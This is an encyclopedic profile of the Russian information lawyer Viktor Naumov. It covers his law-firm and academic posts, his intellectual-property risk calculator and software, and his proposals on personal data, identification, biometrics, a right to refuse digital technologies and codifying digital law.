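# Viktor Naumov, Russian information lawyer and legal scholar

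## Who is Viktor Naumov, and what posts has he held?

Viktor (or Victor) Borisovich Naumov is a Russian lawyer and legal scholar who specializes in information law, the branch of Russian law that governs creating, sharing, restricting and protecting information. He has long combined legal practice with research. In St. Petersburg he was a partner at the international law firm Dentons and then at Nextons, the independent firm that Dentons' Russian practice became. In Moscow he held a post at the Institute of State and Law, the legal research institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences. He also co-wrote two early attempts at legal rules for robots, a draft Russian law in 2016 and proposed international rules in 2017.

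He worked on internet law before turning to robots. Naumov's early book *Law and Internet* collects essays on online jurisdiction, spam, domain names, personal data and the responsibility of providers that only carry other people's material. Of these topics, provider responsibility is probably the most closely connected to robotics. When a provider's equipment transmits something unlawful, a court has to decide which person, if any, is liable, and connected devices raise the same problem with fewer people involved. In the lecture slides *Вызову праву в условиях цифровой трансформации общества* ("Challenges to law in the digital transformation of society"), Naumov (2018) wrote that devices increasingly interact without any person taking a direct part, that this would complicate liability for harm, and that the law had critically few rules on the point. According to the slides, Dentons produced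 the first version of a concept for regulating the Internet of Things (everyday and industrial devices that exchange data over a network) in May 2016, and the robotics draft followed in December. His author page on Math-Net.Ru, a Russian index of scientific papers, *Naumov, Victor Borisovich*, lists his subjects as intellectual property, information technology, personal data, the internet, robotics and state management of innovation.

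### Information law and the Russian degrees

Russian legal theory divides law into branches by subject (the kind of relations each governs) and method of regulation. Information law has been hard to classify this way because people create and pass on information in every sort of relation, from banking to medicine. A 2014 article in the field's journal, Информационное право ("Information Law"), started from the premise that relations in the information sphere should themselves determine the subject and method of regulation. In his lecture slides, Naumov dates the field's appearance to the 1990s and says attitudes to it range from outright denial to calling it a "mega-branch". He thinks it comes closer than any other branch to governing the new kind of society. He is less keen on rival labels, marking "internet law" with one question mark and "digital law" with three.

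Information law has official standing as a field, whatever the theorists think. Efremov (2020), *Информационно-правовой механизм обеспечения государственного суверенитета Российской Федерации*, is a doctoral dissertation on how information law can secure Russia's state sovereignty. Its title page gives the speciality as "12.00.13 — Information law". Naumov also took a higher degree in information law that year.

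Russia has two research degrees. The lower one, Candidate of Sciences, is roughly a PhD. HSE, the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, places it alongside the PhD at level 8 of the international classification of education and says its holders can rise to associate professor. The higher one, Doctor of Sciences, requires a further dissertation, which many scholars write in mid-career and many others never write. A Russian "doctor of legal sciences" therefore has a higher degree than the English word "doctor" suggests.

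Naumov holds both degrees, Candidate and Doctor of Legal Sciences. In 2019 he sat on the editorial board of the Presidential Library's conference volume *Право и информация* ("Law and Information"), which lists him as a Candidate. The abstract of his doctoral dissertation, "The Institution of Identification in Information Law", is dated Moscow, 2020. ("Institution" here means a settled body of legal rules, and "identification" means establishing which person or object a record, account or action belongs to.) Russian scholars circulate the abstract before they defend the dissertation, so the year of the degree is slightly less certain than the year of the work. By 2024 he was signing as a Doctor of Legal Sciences.

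His earlier education is much harder to document. Legal 500, a directory of law firms, has the fullest account of his career, including medals, prizes and committee seats, but lists no degrees. His later author notes give only his highest degree. The subject and university of his first degree, and the title, place and year of his candidate dissertation, are therefore unclear. The 2019 volume shows that he had his candidate degree by that year, and he probably earned it some years earlier, since he was already an associate professor by about then.

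### From an informatics institute to a law firm

Naumov's earliest documented post was at the St. Petersburg Institute for Informatics of the Russian Academy of Sciences. *Internet and Russian Legal Practice*, an English-language appendix to his internet book, lists this affiliation, along with an email address on the institute's server and a website, russianlaw.net. The book reproduces court judgments from mid-1999 to early 2002, and Legal 500 dates his monograph on internet regulation to 2002, so he was at the institute by about that year. There is no record of what his job there was or how long he held it. No biography of him establishes whether he had a technical education, and the affiliation is not enough to show it, since an informatics institute can also employ a lawyer. He kept some tie to the institute, which in 2017 published the article that set out his robotics draft in its proceedings.

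He was probably advising clients before the book came out. Legal 500 credits him with more than 23 years of advice to companies and government bodies. The newest event in the profile is from October 2018, and the profiles of colleagues on the same page mention 2020, which puts the start somewhere in the mid-to-late 1990s. The directory has him taking part in drafting legislation and in business self-regulation from 1999, and then writing a run of advisory documents:

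- recommendations for e-commerce in Russia (2000)
- recommendations on the same subject for a committee of the State Duma, the lower house of parliament (2001)
- guidance on how government bodies should present their websites (2003)
- a plan, with co-authors, for using electronic documents in the commercial court of St. Petersburg and the surrounding region (2006)

These show what he was working on, but not who was paying him. The profile also calls for some caution. Dentons supplied the text of at least one other lawyer's profile in the directory, and this one reads like a firm's own copy and repeatedly uses the word "unique", so its dates and titles are more useful than its praise.

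In *Design and Automation of Business Processes for Technology Rights Management*, Naumov (2024) recalls working almost 20 years earlier in a "transnational consulting structure", where he and his colleagues gathered evidence on how businesses around the world handled their intangible assets. They built a basic management model on that evidence in 2005, so he was in international consulting by about the middle of the decade. He does not name the employer. It may have been the firm that later became Dentons, but an accounting or advisory group fits the description at least as well, because he calls Dentons a "law firm" in the same article and "consulting structure" would be an odd way to describe its predecessor.

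The year he joined the firm that became Dentons is also missing. According to Legal 500, legal directories have ranked Naumov at the top of his field since 2010, and his own slides list the Russian practice's top rankings in intellectual property from the same year. He may well have been at the firm by then, but this is only an inference from the matching dates.

Naumov's career is well documented from 2016, when he and his colleague Vladislav Arkhipov wrote the robotics draft at Dentons. When the tax lawyer Vasilii Markov joined the firm, the announcement quoted Naumov as managing partner of the St. Petersburg office. It survives as Kinney Recruiting's *Partner Vasilii Markov Joins Dentons With Team of Tax Practitioners*. Markov's previous job ended in 2017, according to Legal 500, so Naumov was probably running the office that year. He also led Dentons' Russian practice in intellectual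 property, information technology and telecommunications, and from October 2018 he oversaw its new Legal Innovations Laboratory. In 2024 he was managing partner of the St. Petersburg office of Nextons, the same job under the new firm's name.

Alongside the practice he collected advisory seats, most of them on the regulation of technology. Legal 500 lists these for the period around 2018:

- membership of the main working group on regulation for the Digital Economy of the Russian Federation, a government programme
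- leadership of a working group on cyber-physical systems (machines that combine computing with physical parts, such as robots) at the Skolkovo Foundation, which supports innovation
- a place on a State Duma expert council on the digital economy and blockchain
- a place on a Federal Antimonopoly Service advisory board on competition in information technology

The directory gives no start or end dates for any of them. He also founded and runs Preserved Culture, a project unrelated to technology law that has released more than 30 books and DVDs and three documentaries on Russian heritage sites and cultural figures.

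### The Institute of State and Law

Naumov's link with the Institute goes back at least to 2016, when he published an article on types of legal identification in its proceedings. That does not prove he worked there, since journals also publish outside authors. The first firm evidence of a post there is the robotics paper, *Artificial intelligence and autonomous devices in legal context* (Arkhipov and Naumov, 2017), which lists his affiliations as St. Petersburg State University, Dentons and the Institute.

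He worked there in the sector (a small research department) for information law and international information security. He was a senior researcher around 2018 and a principal researcher by 2024. Principal researcher is the top research grade in Russian academic institutes and normally goes to holders of the higher doctorate, so he was probably promoted after his 2020 dissertation, although no source gives the date.

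The grade is a rank and does not mean that he ran the sector. The programme for the Institute's annual information law conference in February 2024, *Седьмая Международная научно-практическая конференция «Бачиловские чтения»* (2024) ("Seventh Bachilov Readings"), lists Tatyana Polyakova as both principal researcher and acting head of a sector. Polyakova and Naumov had published an article together in 2016 on identifying people in state and private computer systems, and in 2022 they edited the papers of the fourth Bachilov Readings with Aleksei Minbaleev.

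Naumov also won two grants in 2018 from the Russian Foundation for Fundamental Research, a state funder. One was for work on the legal and ethical sides of AI and robotics, and the other was for work on the regulation of information security. These were his two main lines of research in those years.

Naumov's work at the law firm and the Institute overlapped in his writing. His 2024 article on intellectual property lists the Institute as his affiliation but draws on his experience as a practising lawyer, including more than 30 projects by the practice he headed.

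### University teaching

Naumov's longest documented teaching affiliation is with St. Petersburg State University. It appears among his affiliations in 2017, and Legal 500 describes him as an associate professor lecturing in both the Economics and the Law Faculties. The only course the directory identifies is an online one on internet regulation in Russia, which he wrote with Arkhipov and which the directory calls the country's first. The profile runs together the names of two platforms, Coursera and the Russian site Open Education, so it is a little unclear where the course was offered. In 2018 the St. Petersburg city government gave him a prize for achievements in higher education.

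Leningrad State University is a different institution, despite the similar name. He headed a sector of the Centre of Urban Studies there, which looks more like a research post than a teaching one. The evidence is the set of lecture slides. Their cover is dated 14 December 2014, but the page footers are dated 14 December 2018, and the slides discuss a study that Dentons carried out between May and November 2018. The cover date is almost certainly a slip, so it is not evidence that he was at either the university or the Institute in 2014. In 2020 he also published an article on commercial identification systems, *Организационно-правовой анализ развития коммерческих цифровых систем идентификации* (Naumov, 2020), in the university's law journal.

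The slides give the best surviving view of how he teaches. He names new technologies after objects from Russian fairy tales and lists unsolved legal problems for each. The magic ring makes contactless payments, which raises the question of what happens if it pays by accident or someone copies it. The hut on chicken legs is a smart home, whose devices gather so much data that it becomes harder to tell personal information from technical information. The stove that drives itself is a driverless car, and students have to consider who must supervise it, on what terms to insure it and who answers for a crash. The tablecloth that lays itself with food is a 3D printer, and students are asked who is liable when an object that a consumer printed at home hurts somebody. Shortly before the last few slides, which advertise Dentons, he turns to cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival,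 which Russian law at the time neither banned nor licensed.

His most recent known post is at Kutafin Moscow State Law University. The legal news agency RAPSI reported from the St. Petersburg International Legal Forum on 25 June 2026. Its report, *Цифровое законодательство нужно систематизировать и кодифицировать* (2026) ("Digital legislation needs to be systematised and codified"), calls him a professor in the university's department of information law and digital technologies. The wording suggests that he has a job in the department, though in Russia "professor" can also be an academic title that a scholar keeps for life. What he teaches there and when he started are not on record. He did not mention Kutafin in his 2024 author's note, so he may have joined later or left it out.

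RAPSI mentions neither Nextons nor the Institute, but this is only weak evidence that he had left them. News reports usually give a speaker one title, and an academic title is the natural choice at a session on legislation. The last confirmation of both posts is Naumov's 2024 article, which cites a web page he consulted on 24 July of that year. Whether he still held the posts in late 2026 is unknown.

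## What did Naumov's law practice do at Dentons and Nextons?

Much of Naumov's practice at Dentons was ordinary advice for companies that build, buy or sell technology. According to Legal 500's profiles of his colleagues, the partner Georgy Pchelintsev handled software purchases, outsourcing contracts and venture investment, while Vladislav Arkhipov advised on personal data, website blocking, age ratings and video games. Naumov advised clients, handled disputes and prepared an international study of what counts as a banking, medical, communications or trade secret and how a company may share such information. Some commissions were closer to lawmaking, including the Grishin draft on robotics.

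The practice also had a less common line of work in intellectual property management, which is how a company records, protects, values and uses its inventions, software, trademarks and know-how. The projects that Naumov draws on in his 2024 article were for large Russian industrial, technology and financial groups. They led to a risk model, a software product and a proposal to change Russian law. The work continued after Dentons left Russia.

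### From Dentons to Nextons

Dentons had been in St. Petersburg since 1993. It had more than 250 lawyers and other employees in Russia when the country invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to Global Legal Post's *Dentons to spin out 250-strong Russian arm into independent firm*. In March the firm announced that it would leave Russia and that its Moscow and St. Petersburg offices would become an independent firm. More than a dozen other international firms had announced their departure in the week before. Dentons' chief executive, Elliott Portnoy, said he hoped the two sides could "come back together when it is lawfully and practically possible", according to the British Law Gazette.

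The split took about nine months. The ABA Journal's *Is there a way back for international law firms in Russia?* reports that a Dentons spokeswoman said in April 2022 that the offices would stay in the firm's Europe region until they became independent. They became independent on 1 January 2023 as Nextons, with a team of 130 lawyers. (The earlier figure of 250 included other staff, so the two numbers do not show how many people left.) In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2022), Dentons called Nextons its "preferred law firm in Russia" and said the two firms would work together for international clients where sanctions and Dentons' own policies allowed it. There is no record of how much work they have shared since then.

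Naumov's practice seems to have stayed largely intact after the change from Dentons to Nextons. He kept the St. Petersburg office, and his team continued developing the software that Dentons' Russian company had registered in 2021.

### How the management method works

Naumov's management model starts when a company plans to create something and ends when the asset has served its business purpose. In between there are four stages:

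1. **Record.** The company lists what it has created or bought, who made it and which documents prove its rights.
2. **Protect.** It registers patents and trademarks where that makes sense, signs the necessary contracts and keeps know-how confidential.
3. **Value.** It works out what the asset is worth to the business.
4. **Use.** It puts the asset into its own products, licenses it to others or sells it.

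Other tasks can run alongside these, such as watching for infringements or mapping competitors' patents.

Most clients come for legal protection of what they own, and Naumov's examples of what goes wrong are ordinary. Developers reuse code from a previous job or take code with them when they leave. Someone adds an open-source library without reading the licence. A manager with a stake in a similar business borrows ideas for it and then hires away the developers. In a group of companies, one subsidiary may not know what another owns.

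Naumov's average client has about six departments that deal with intellectual property and several thousand documents and protected items, too many for anyone to track from memory. Smaller businesses can often manage by hand, and he does not recommend an elaborate system for everyone. He says he has never found two identical systems, even at companies in the same industry with similar finances.

The main tool is a register, a set of linked databases that covers assets, rights, people, documents and deadlines. Suppose a company wants to write a new program by modifying an existing one. The project plan states which software the team will write, buy or change. Staff then open a record in the register and check, before the work starts, whether the company has enough rights to make the changes or needs a licence. They use the same record to follow the paperwork for the finished program, and anyone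 involved can add notes, which may be useful evidence in a dispute years later.

The second tool is a risk map built into the register. For each risk, it records the possible consequences, the person responsible, the assets affected and what the company has done so far. The map helps the company keep track of problems, but it does not show a finance director how much money is at stake. Lawyers tend to describe a risk as "low" or "very high", and Naumov's third tool, the risk calculator, is meant to express it as a sum of money, which is how the people who approve budgets think.

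### The risk calculator

The practice built the calculator with ISAR, a Russian institute that specialises in risk analysis for management decisions. The calculator combines court statistics with an assessment of the company's procedures to produce a range of possible losses with a probability for each. Naumov names two techniques, decision trees and simulation, but does not give the formula.

A decision tree breaks a risk into a chain of events and gives each one a probability. Court records can show how often owners win and how much judges award, and a review of the company's procedures can suggest how likely an infringement is. In a simulation, a computer runs through the chain thousands of times, picks each outcome at random according to its probability, and counts the results.

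In this example with invented numbers, a company releases 50 software products a year and has weak internal checks.

- Each product has a 20% chance of containing someone else's code without a valid licence.
- If it does, there is a 25% chance that the owner finds out and sues.
- If the owner sues, there is a 60% chance that the owner wins.
- A winning owner gets 1 million rubles in 70% of cases, 10 million in 25% and 100 million in 5%.

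Multiplying the first three figures (0.20 × 0.25 × 0.60) gives each product a 3% chance of costing the company money. The average award is 8.2 million rubles, so the average loss is 246,000 rubles per product, or 12.3 million a year for all 50.

Losses in any single year can differ widely from that average. If the products are independent of each other, a simulation would show no losses in about 22% of years and at least one award of 100 million rubles in about 7%. The company can then judge whether it could survive a bad year and how much to spend on better checks. If the checks cut the first probability from 20% to 5%, the average annual loss falls to about 3.1 million rubles and the chance of a 100-million-ruble award falls to about 2%. The checks would then be worth up to about 9 million rubles a year, and perhaps more, since one very large award could ruin the company.

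These numbers are simple enough to work out the same results by hand. Simulation is useful because a real company has many kinds of assets and disputes, and awards can fall anywhere in a wide range.

The largest awards matter most but are the hardest to estimate because there are so few. Naumov cites Russian judgments for $6 million, 127 million rubles at 2013 prices, and 743 million rubles, the last of which led to a bankruptcy. Court statistics also exclude disputes that companies settle privately.

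### The system at MTS

The calculator's best-known user is the mobile operator MTS, which introduced the system in July 2019 and had about 78 million subscribers in Russia at the time. Dentons announced the project in a press release, *«МТС» в сотрудничестве с Dentons создала систему выявления и оценки юридических рисков* (2019) ("MTS, with Dentons, created a system for identifying and assessing legal risks"), which the legal journal *Zakon* ("Law") ran as advertising. Ruslan Ibragimov, MTS's vice-president for legal affairs, said the company needed prompt information about potential risks because it was expanding into television, cloud computing and financial services.

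The calculator was part of a larger project. Naumov's team first studied the MTS processes in which intellectual property problems could arise, then recommended changes and trained staff from different departments. MTS also set fixed points in its processes where someone had to make a decision about intellectual property. Naumov called the project one of his practice's longest and largest of the previous two years.

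The calculator reached the 2019 shortlist of the Financial Times Innovative Lawyers Awards, in the technology category for innovation in the business of law. The Russian magazine Legal Insight gave the MTS project its 2019 prize for effective intellectual property management. There is little evidence on whether the system worked. Neither Naumov's article nor the press release gives figures for MTS's disputes before and after July 2019, or compares the calculator's forecasts with actual losses.

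### The Legal Innovations Lab and its software

By then the practice had a unit for building legal technology, the Legal Innovations Laboratory. In June 2017 Dentons had joined the state nuclear corporation Rosatom and four other organisations in a consortium on knowledge management, the organised collection and reuse of what an institution's staff know. The consortium spent two years on the subject, including how to manage legal knowledge. Dentons announced the Lab in 2018 and said it would automate legal and administrative work, cooperate with Russian startups, adapt foreign products for the Russian market and advise clients on new technology (Dentons, 2018).

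The 2018 announcement says that Andrey Neznamov, Naumov's co-author on the Model Convention, would lead the Lab. Naumov's 2024 article names only D. A. Savelyev as head, so Savelyev probably took over from Neznamov. The Lab worked on AI with the Russian technology company Yandex, in a project called Lawrify, and with the Russian Academy of Sciences.

Its main product is the Legal Operating System, a workspace for a company's lawyers. Naumov thought of the name in about 2020, by analogy with a computer's operating system. The software implements the register and the risk map. It links records of court cases, claims, contracts and other documents, tasks, assets and risks, and each item of intellectual property has its own card. Managers and lawyers see different screens depending on their access rights. The program runs in a web browser but is hosted on the company's internal network, so confidential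 files can stay in-house. The developers wrote the first version in Java and Kotlin, then changed the architecture and moved to Python.

Naumov reports results from two clients. At Eqvanta, a Russian financial group, staff worked 23.4% faster and found documents 29.2% faster. Errors fell by 24.2% and overdue tasks by 22.6%, and the company lost no documents. The project won a Legal Insight prize in 2022. KDV Group, a large food producer, has more than 1,300 trademarks. A report on where its marks have protection now takes 10 to 20 minutes instead of one to two hours, and a report on one type of product takes five minutes instead of 30 to 60.

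These figures come from internal studies after six months of use, and the article mentions no control group. It also doesn't explain how Eqvanta measured working speed or what counted as an error. Eqvanta set up six new business processes as part of the project, which could account for some of the improvement regardless of the software. The KDV figures are easier to believe, because pulling a list from a database is quicker than compiling one by hand, but they cover only two routine tasks. Naumov also helped develop the product he is reporting on, and his firm supplies it.

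### Legal protection for "documented technologies"

The projects also convinced Naumov that Russian law has a serious gap, because it only weakly protects the engineering drawings and technical documentation that companies spend heavily on. Copyright arises automatically, but it protects only the form of a document, so a rival can't copy the drawings but can build what they show. A patent can protect the technical solution itself, but registration is slow and expensive, requires disclosing part of the information, and may fail. The remaining option is to keep the documentation secret as know-how, but a leak is hard to detect and even harder to prove.

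Naumov gives the example of an engineering firm that designs a complex installation without patenting it. The firm gives the customer the documentation needed to maintain the installation. If a competitor gets hold of the documents, it can study the solutions and sell similar installations without paying for the research. He thinks Russian manufacturers have been losing out in this way for a long time.

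He proposes adding a new protected object, "documented technologies", to the law. Repeating a project from the same documentation, or changing the documentation, would require the owner's permission. He would treat an engineer's plans similarly to an architect's, following the existing Russian rule for architecture, urban planning and landscape design, under which constructing a building from an architect's plans counts as using the architect's work.

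Russia's intellectual property legislation once included a similar legal construct, the "unified technology", for technologies made up of several parts. Naumov blames its failure on poor drafting, and lawmakers later removed it. He does not say which wording caused the problem or how his own version would avoid it.

The proposal has some fairly clear problems, though no published criticism of it is on record. A patent office checks that an invention is new before granting a monopoly. Naumov's outline includes no such check, so a company might write up a well-known process and claim control over its use. He does not say in the outline how long protection would last, or what happens to an engineer who independently reaches the same solution. The rule on changes could also be hard on customers. A factory that had paid for its installation might need the designer's permission to update the drawings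 after a repair, which would give the designer a strong bargaining position in every later maintenance contract.

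## What has Naumov argued about the internet, personal data and identification?

Outside intellectual property, Naumov has written mostly about how the law should treat people and their data online. He has long complained that Russian lawmakers add rules one technology at a time and that different laws use the same words in different ways, which makes it hard to tell which rules apply. He usually proposes common definitions. Around 2020 he also began to argue for a right to refuse digital technology in some parts of life.

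### The early internet book

When Naumov wrote *Law and Internet*, Russian courts had decided few cases about the internet. In the book's English appendix, he observed that the disputes of the previous two years were all about intellectual property, either copyright or trademarks and company names. People running websites had little guidance, and he wanted to help them as well as scholars, so he included legal advice that readers could adapt to their own work. The final section sets out a method for handling the legal side of an internet project, with rules of use that he had developed by this method for several Russian sites.

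He was also keen on self-regulation, in which companies and users agree on their own rules. He thought it had been very successful in the West, and he reprinted the texts of two of the most successful Russian attempts. He relies on it much less in his later proposals, most of which need legislation.

Naumov acknowledges that the book leaves out online contracts and payments, consumer protection and advertising, and covers electronic documents only briefly. The book dates from about 2002, so its discussion of personal data predates Russia's main law on the subject, passed in 2006.

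### What counts as personal data?

The 2006 law defines personal data as any information relating to a person who has been or could be identified, directly or indirectly. In *The legal definition of personal data in the regulatory environment*, Arkhipov and Naumov (2016) presented the problem as a conflict between formal certainty and technological development. The word "indirectly" causes much of the trouble. For example, an unnamed list of places a phone has visited may identify nobody when a company collects it, but identify the phone's owner once the company buys a second database to compare it with. The company then has new legal duties, even though neither the list nor the law has changed.

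Russian authorities have disagreed about what counts as personal data, even in simple cases. In 2017 the communications ministry wrote that a phone number could be personal data, while the regulator, Roskomnadzor, repeatedly said it was personal data only when combined with other information. Some courts have held that a taxpayer number, or a surname with initials, is not personal data. The disagreement affects many organisations and sole traders in Russia. Roskomnadzor estimated that more than 6 million of them process personal data, though its register had only about 434,000 entries in January 2022.

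In a Russian-language article, also from 2016, Naumov and Arkhipov proposed narrowing the definition of personal data. Kyrill Zyubanov, a legal scholar at HSE, calls such proposals "barely acceptable" (2023) because the law exists to protect privacy and give people some control over their data, and a narrower definition would reduce that protection and control. He agrees that people need to know what the term covers, but in *The Scope of the Personal Data Concept in Russia* he offers four tests instead: whether there is information, whether it concerns a living individual (not a company, for example), whether it relates to that person, and whether someone could work out who the person is. The last two depend on context, such as why an organisation uses the data and with what result.

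Zyubanov's tests would protect more people, but a company would still have to assess each database individually, and Naumov and Arkhipov wanted to reduce the uncertainty this creates. Like them, Dobrobaba (2023), in *Concept of personal data*, found the definition of personal data so broad that almost any information fits it, and concluded that this prevents the law from protecting people adequately.

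### Secrecy of communications

After studying the rules and a large body of case law, Naumov and four co-authors, led by Arkhipov, argued that secrecy of communications limits the large-scale analysis of data independently of personal data law. A phone company that wanted to study how crowds move through a city, for example, would have to consider both bodies of law. They wrote the paper, *Secrecy of telecommunications as a sui generis limitation for data circumvention* (2020), for a St. Petersburg conference in November 2019. ("Sui generis" means "of its own kind", and "circumvention" seems to be a mistranslation of the Russian word for circulation.)

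Naumov and his co-authors wanted to make more of this analysis possible. They proposed redefining the main concepts, making the definition of personal data more certain, and recognising in law that a company can anonymise records by removing "linking codes", which connect a record to a person. This would give companies a clear procedure, but it may not always protect the people in the records. A location history with no code in it can still make someone easy to recognise by showing where they sleep and work.

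In *Роль идентификации в институте тайны связи* ("The role of identification in the institution of secrecy of communications"), Anzhelika Izotova (2022) treats the possibility of identifying the user as one of the features that make a communication secret in law. On that view, whether anyone can still recognise the user matters more than whether a company has removed a code. She also recommends considering the risk of harm and the context in which people shared the information.

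Russia has since adopted some formal rules on anonymisation. *TMT Legal Digest 2025*, an annual review by the law firm ALRUD, reports new regulations on depersonalising data for a state system called Gosozero ("state lake"). It says that how they work should become clear only in the coming years.

### Why identification needs common rules

Naumov's 2020 dissertation is about identification, and he published an article on commercial identification systems in the same year. He argues that identification has become a distinct institution of Russian law but has no agreed terms or principles and no common legal regime. These claims are a little hard to reconcile, since lawyers normally expect an institution to have some of those things already. He probably means that rules on identification exist, but nobody has made them consistent.

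For most of history this did not matter much. Naumov (2020) gives the example of late medieval bankers in Tuscany, who relied on witnesses to confirm a borrower's identity. Later, officials checked papers, and each branch of law developed methods for its own purposes, as criminal investigators did. The internet changed this because electronic records now underlie most kinds of legal relations.

The systems he compares have very different standards for counting a person as "identified". To open a standard account on the Russian state's login system, a user enters a pension insurance number and passport details, which government agencies check. With OpenID, a widely used standard for logging in to one site through an account on another, the site relies on the other service's information, which may be only what the user typed into a social network. Under 2018 rules for messaging apps, the user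 has to show control of a phone number, which can be done by text message.

Naumov proposes that the law should define a few basic ideas for all of these systems:

- **Identification** is a process with several possible stages, such as registering a user, checking that a returning user is the same person, and deciding what that user may do.
- **An identifier** is any unique information that links a person or object to information about them in a computer system.
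- **Identification infrastructure** covers the systems, the people and organisations involved, and what each of them does.
- **The result** is a legal fact, meaning an event that gives people rights or duties.

The definition of an identifier still needs work, because Naumov leaves open whether an identifier must always point to one person. He mentions "group identification", as when a shop that sells alcohol only needs to know that a customer is an adult, which is true of millions of people. He also says little about principles. He wants identification to be secure and reliable, and suggests that the state may need new supervisory powers and that the law should penalise unreliable or unlawful identification, but he does not draft the rules.

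### An example: logging in with your face

Suppose a woman uses facial recognition to log in to her bank. Naumov divides biometric identification into three steps:

1. The system records her face when she signs up.
2. Software turns the recording into a mathematical code, the biometric sample, and stores it.
3. When she logs in, the software compares her face with the stored sample.

No two pictures of a face are identical, so the software looks for a close match, and someone has to decide how close it must be. A looser setting lets in more impostors, while a stricter one locks out more of the bank's real customers.

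In Naumov's terms, the stored code is the identifier, because it links the woman to her account. A match is a legal fact, and it allows the bank to act on her instructions. If a thief fools the camera, the system will also record a match, and the thief can empty the account. The bank may then blame the company that runs the biometric system, that company may blame the software developer, and all of them may blame the customer. This is why Naumov thinks it is important to establish who takes part in identification and what each of them is responsible for.

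Naumov's main worry about biometrics is that they are fairly easy to steal and use. Soon after Apple introduced fingerprint unlocking, the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, broke into devices with copied fingerprints. People can't change their face the way they can change a stolen password. Naumov notes that a stolen biometric is less useful when services combine methods, for example by also checking that the login comes from a familiar phone.

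Naumov's terms for biometrics are not always consistent. He separates "static" biometrics, which people have from birth, from "dynamic" ones, which can change over time, but he puts the iris in both groups. The slip is small, but it would matter in a statute that set different rules for each group.

### Secrecy of identification

In early 2020 Naumov was one of the experts who worked on a proposed "digital sphere" chapter of the Russian constitution. Its supporters included Natalya Kasperskaya and Igor Ashmanov, two well-known figures in the Russian software industry. The draft included a right to the "secrecy of identification", which Naumov also discusses in his dissertation. The chapter did not become part of the constitution.

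The draft wording that Naumov quotes does not define this secrecy. By analogy with secrecy of communications, it probably means that outsiders need a lawful reason to learn when, where or how a person identified themselves. This could matter because, for example, the messaging rules require a phone company to know every messaging app a customer uses, which can reveal something about the customer even if nobody reads the messages.

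Naumov considers it extremely dangerous that companies and governments may come to identify people by analysing large amounts of data, without those people taking part or even knowing. Keeping the results secret would limit who sees them but would not prevent the analysis, so the law would also have to restrict when anyone may identify a person.

### The right to refuse digital technologies

The same draft chapter included a right to refuse digital technologies without losing any ordinary rights. Naumov developed the idea in a 2022 conference paper whose title asks whether such a refusal is an absurdity or a new human right. He argues that people cannot freely agree to use systems that they don't fully understand and whose risks nobody has properly assessed. In his view, trust in technology should come from good experience with it rather than from compulsion.

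In *Право на отказ от цифровых технологий в сфере искусственного интеллекта* ("The right to refuse digital technologies in the field of artificial intelligence"), Naumov (2024) argued for a limited right of refusal. It would apply only in areas listed by law, where experts from several disciplines had found a possible threat to people or society. In those areas, consent could not be assumed by default. It would have to be explicit, informed and voluntary, and people could withdraw it at any time, as they already can with consent to the use of personal data.

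He contrasts this with a 2022 law on the state's Unified Biometric System, which organisations that process biometric data now have to use. Organisations could transfer data to the system without asking the people concerned. Anyone who wants to refuse must do so in writing and in person at a public services centre. Under Naumov's rule, the bank customer would stay out of the system until she chose to join.

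Fedotov, Naumov and colleagues (2024), in *Право на отказ от цифровых технологий: результаты экспертного опроса* ("The right to refuse digital technologies: results of an expert survey"), trace the idea of such a right to an Orthodox Christian movement of the early 2000s. Some believers feared that taxpayer numbers were the mark of the Antichrist. In 2006 the state changed the tax code so that people who were not sole traders could leave the number off their tax returns. Naumov and his co-authors regard this as the first legal step towards a right to refuse. They also want people to have a right to deal with a human instead of a chatbot, for instance when booking a doctor's appointment.

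For the survey, they questioned more than 200 participants in a media law conference in autumn 2023. In most cases respondents chose the answers that let people refuse a technology. The authors do not claim that the sample was representative, and people at a media law conference have probably thought about these risks more than most.

Naumov also cites a 2021 report by Russia's presidential human rights council as an important sign of support, but he co-wrote it. The report goes further than his own proposal. It omits his list of areas and says that citizens may refuse to deal with the state and society electronically without giving a reason. The law has changed in at least one respect. Since September 2024, educational institutions have had to teach students without e-learning if they apply to opt out. Healthcare was moving in the opposite direction, with a plan to switch the whole system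 to electronic medical records in 2024.

The hardest question is which areas should be on the list. Paper forms and staffed counters cost money, and Naumov accepts that the state can't keep them everywhere. He leaves the choice of areas to later discussion, so it is difficult to estimate how much the right would cost or how many people it would help. A short list might change very little, while a long one could require many offices to run two systems for years.

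### The call for a digital code

Naumov called for a single information code well before his dissertation. In *Вызовы праву в эпоху цифровой экономики* ("Challenges to law in the era of the digital economy"), slides for a May 2018 lecture, Naumov (2018) described Russian regulation as being in a "period of patches". His example was the main law on information, which began in 2006 with terms such as "information system operator". Lawmakers added website owners and hosting providers in 2012, bloggers in 2014, search engine operators in 2015 and news aggregators in 2016, without arranging them in a single hierarchy.

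He proposed a code with a general part and a special part. The general part would hold the shared definitions and rules on identification, jurisdiction, intermediaries and self-regulation. The special part would cover individual subjects such as personal data, secrets, the media and advertising. He also noted the main drawback, that codification is slow.

Eight years later he was still asking for it. At the St. Petersburg legal forum in June 2026, Naumov said that the purpose of digital legislation was to preserve what already works and make people trust information technology as they trust the state and the courts, RAPSI reported. He named three requirements:

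- **Complete information.** People, companies and the state should have all the information they need to make decisions.
- **Reliable information.** They should be able to depend on its being true.
- **Protected information.** Data should stay confidential and not get lost when people send it.

He wants lawmakers to systematise the existing rules first, and only then rewrite them, settle the terminology and produce a code.

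The requirements are sensible aims, but they are not yet specific enough to be legal rules. A code would have to specify who must make information complete or reliable, and what happens if they fail. Requiring completeness could also conflict with Naumov's earlier proposals for secrecy of identification and a right to refuse. Both would let people withhold data, while a tax office or a bank can nearly always make a better decision with more of it.

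Naumov thinks the government has to decide what it wants before anyone can write the code. He asked whether Russia planned to catch up with OpenAI and Claude or to close its digital borders, and admitted that he was exaggerating.

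## How did this work lead to proposals on robots and AI?

Naumov's work on robots grew out of his work on connected devices. Between June 2016 and November 2017 he and his colleagues published three private texts for public discussion: a concept for regulating the Internet of Things, a draft Russian law on robots and a proposed international convention. His later work on AI is mostly about software that produces text, pictures and music, and he has become more interested in limiting where people use it.

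### The Internet of Things concept

Dentons released its "open concept" on 14 June 2016 with RUSSOFT, an association of Russian software companies. According to the firm's announcement, the main aim was to settle the legal vocabulary and agree on the problems. The document suggested that users should be well informed and that participation in the Internet of Things should be voluntary. It also listed areas that needed work, including privacy, security, compatibility between devices, and automated actions and contracts.

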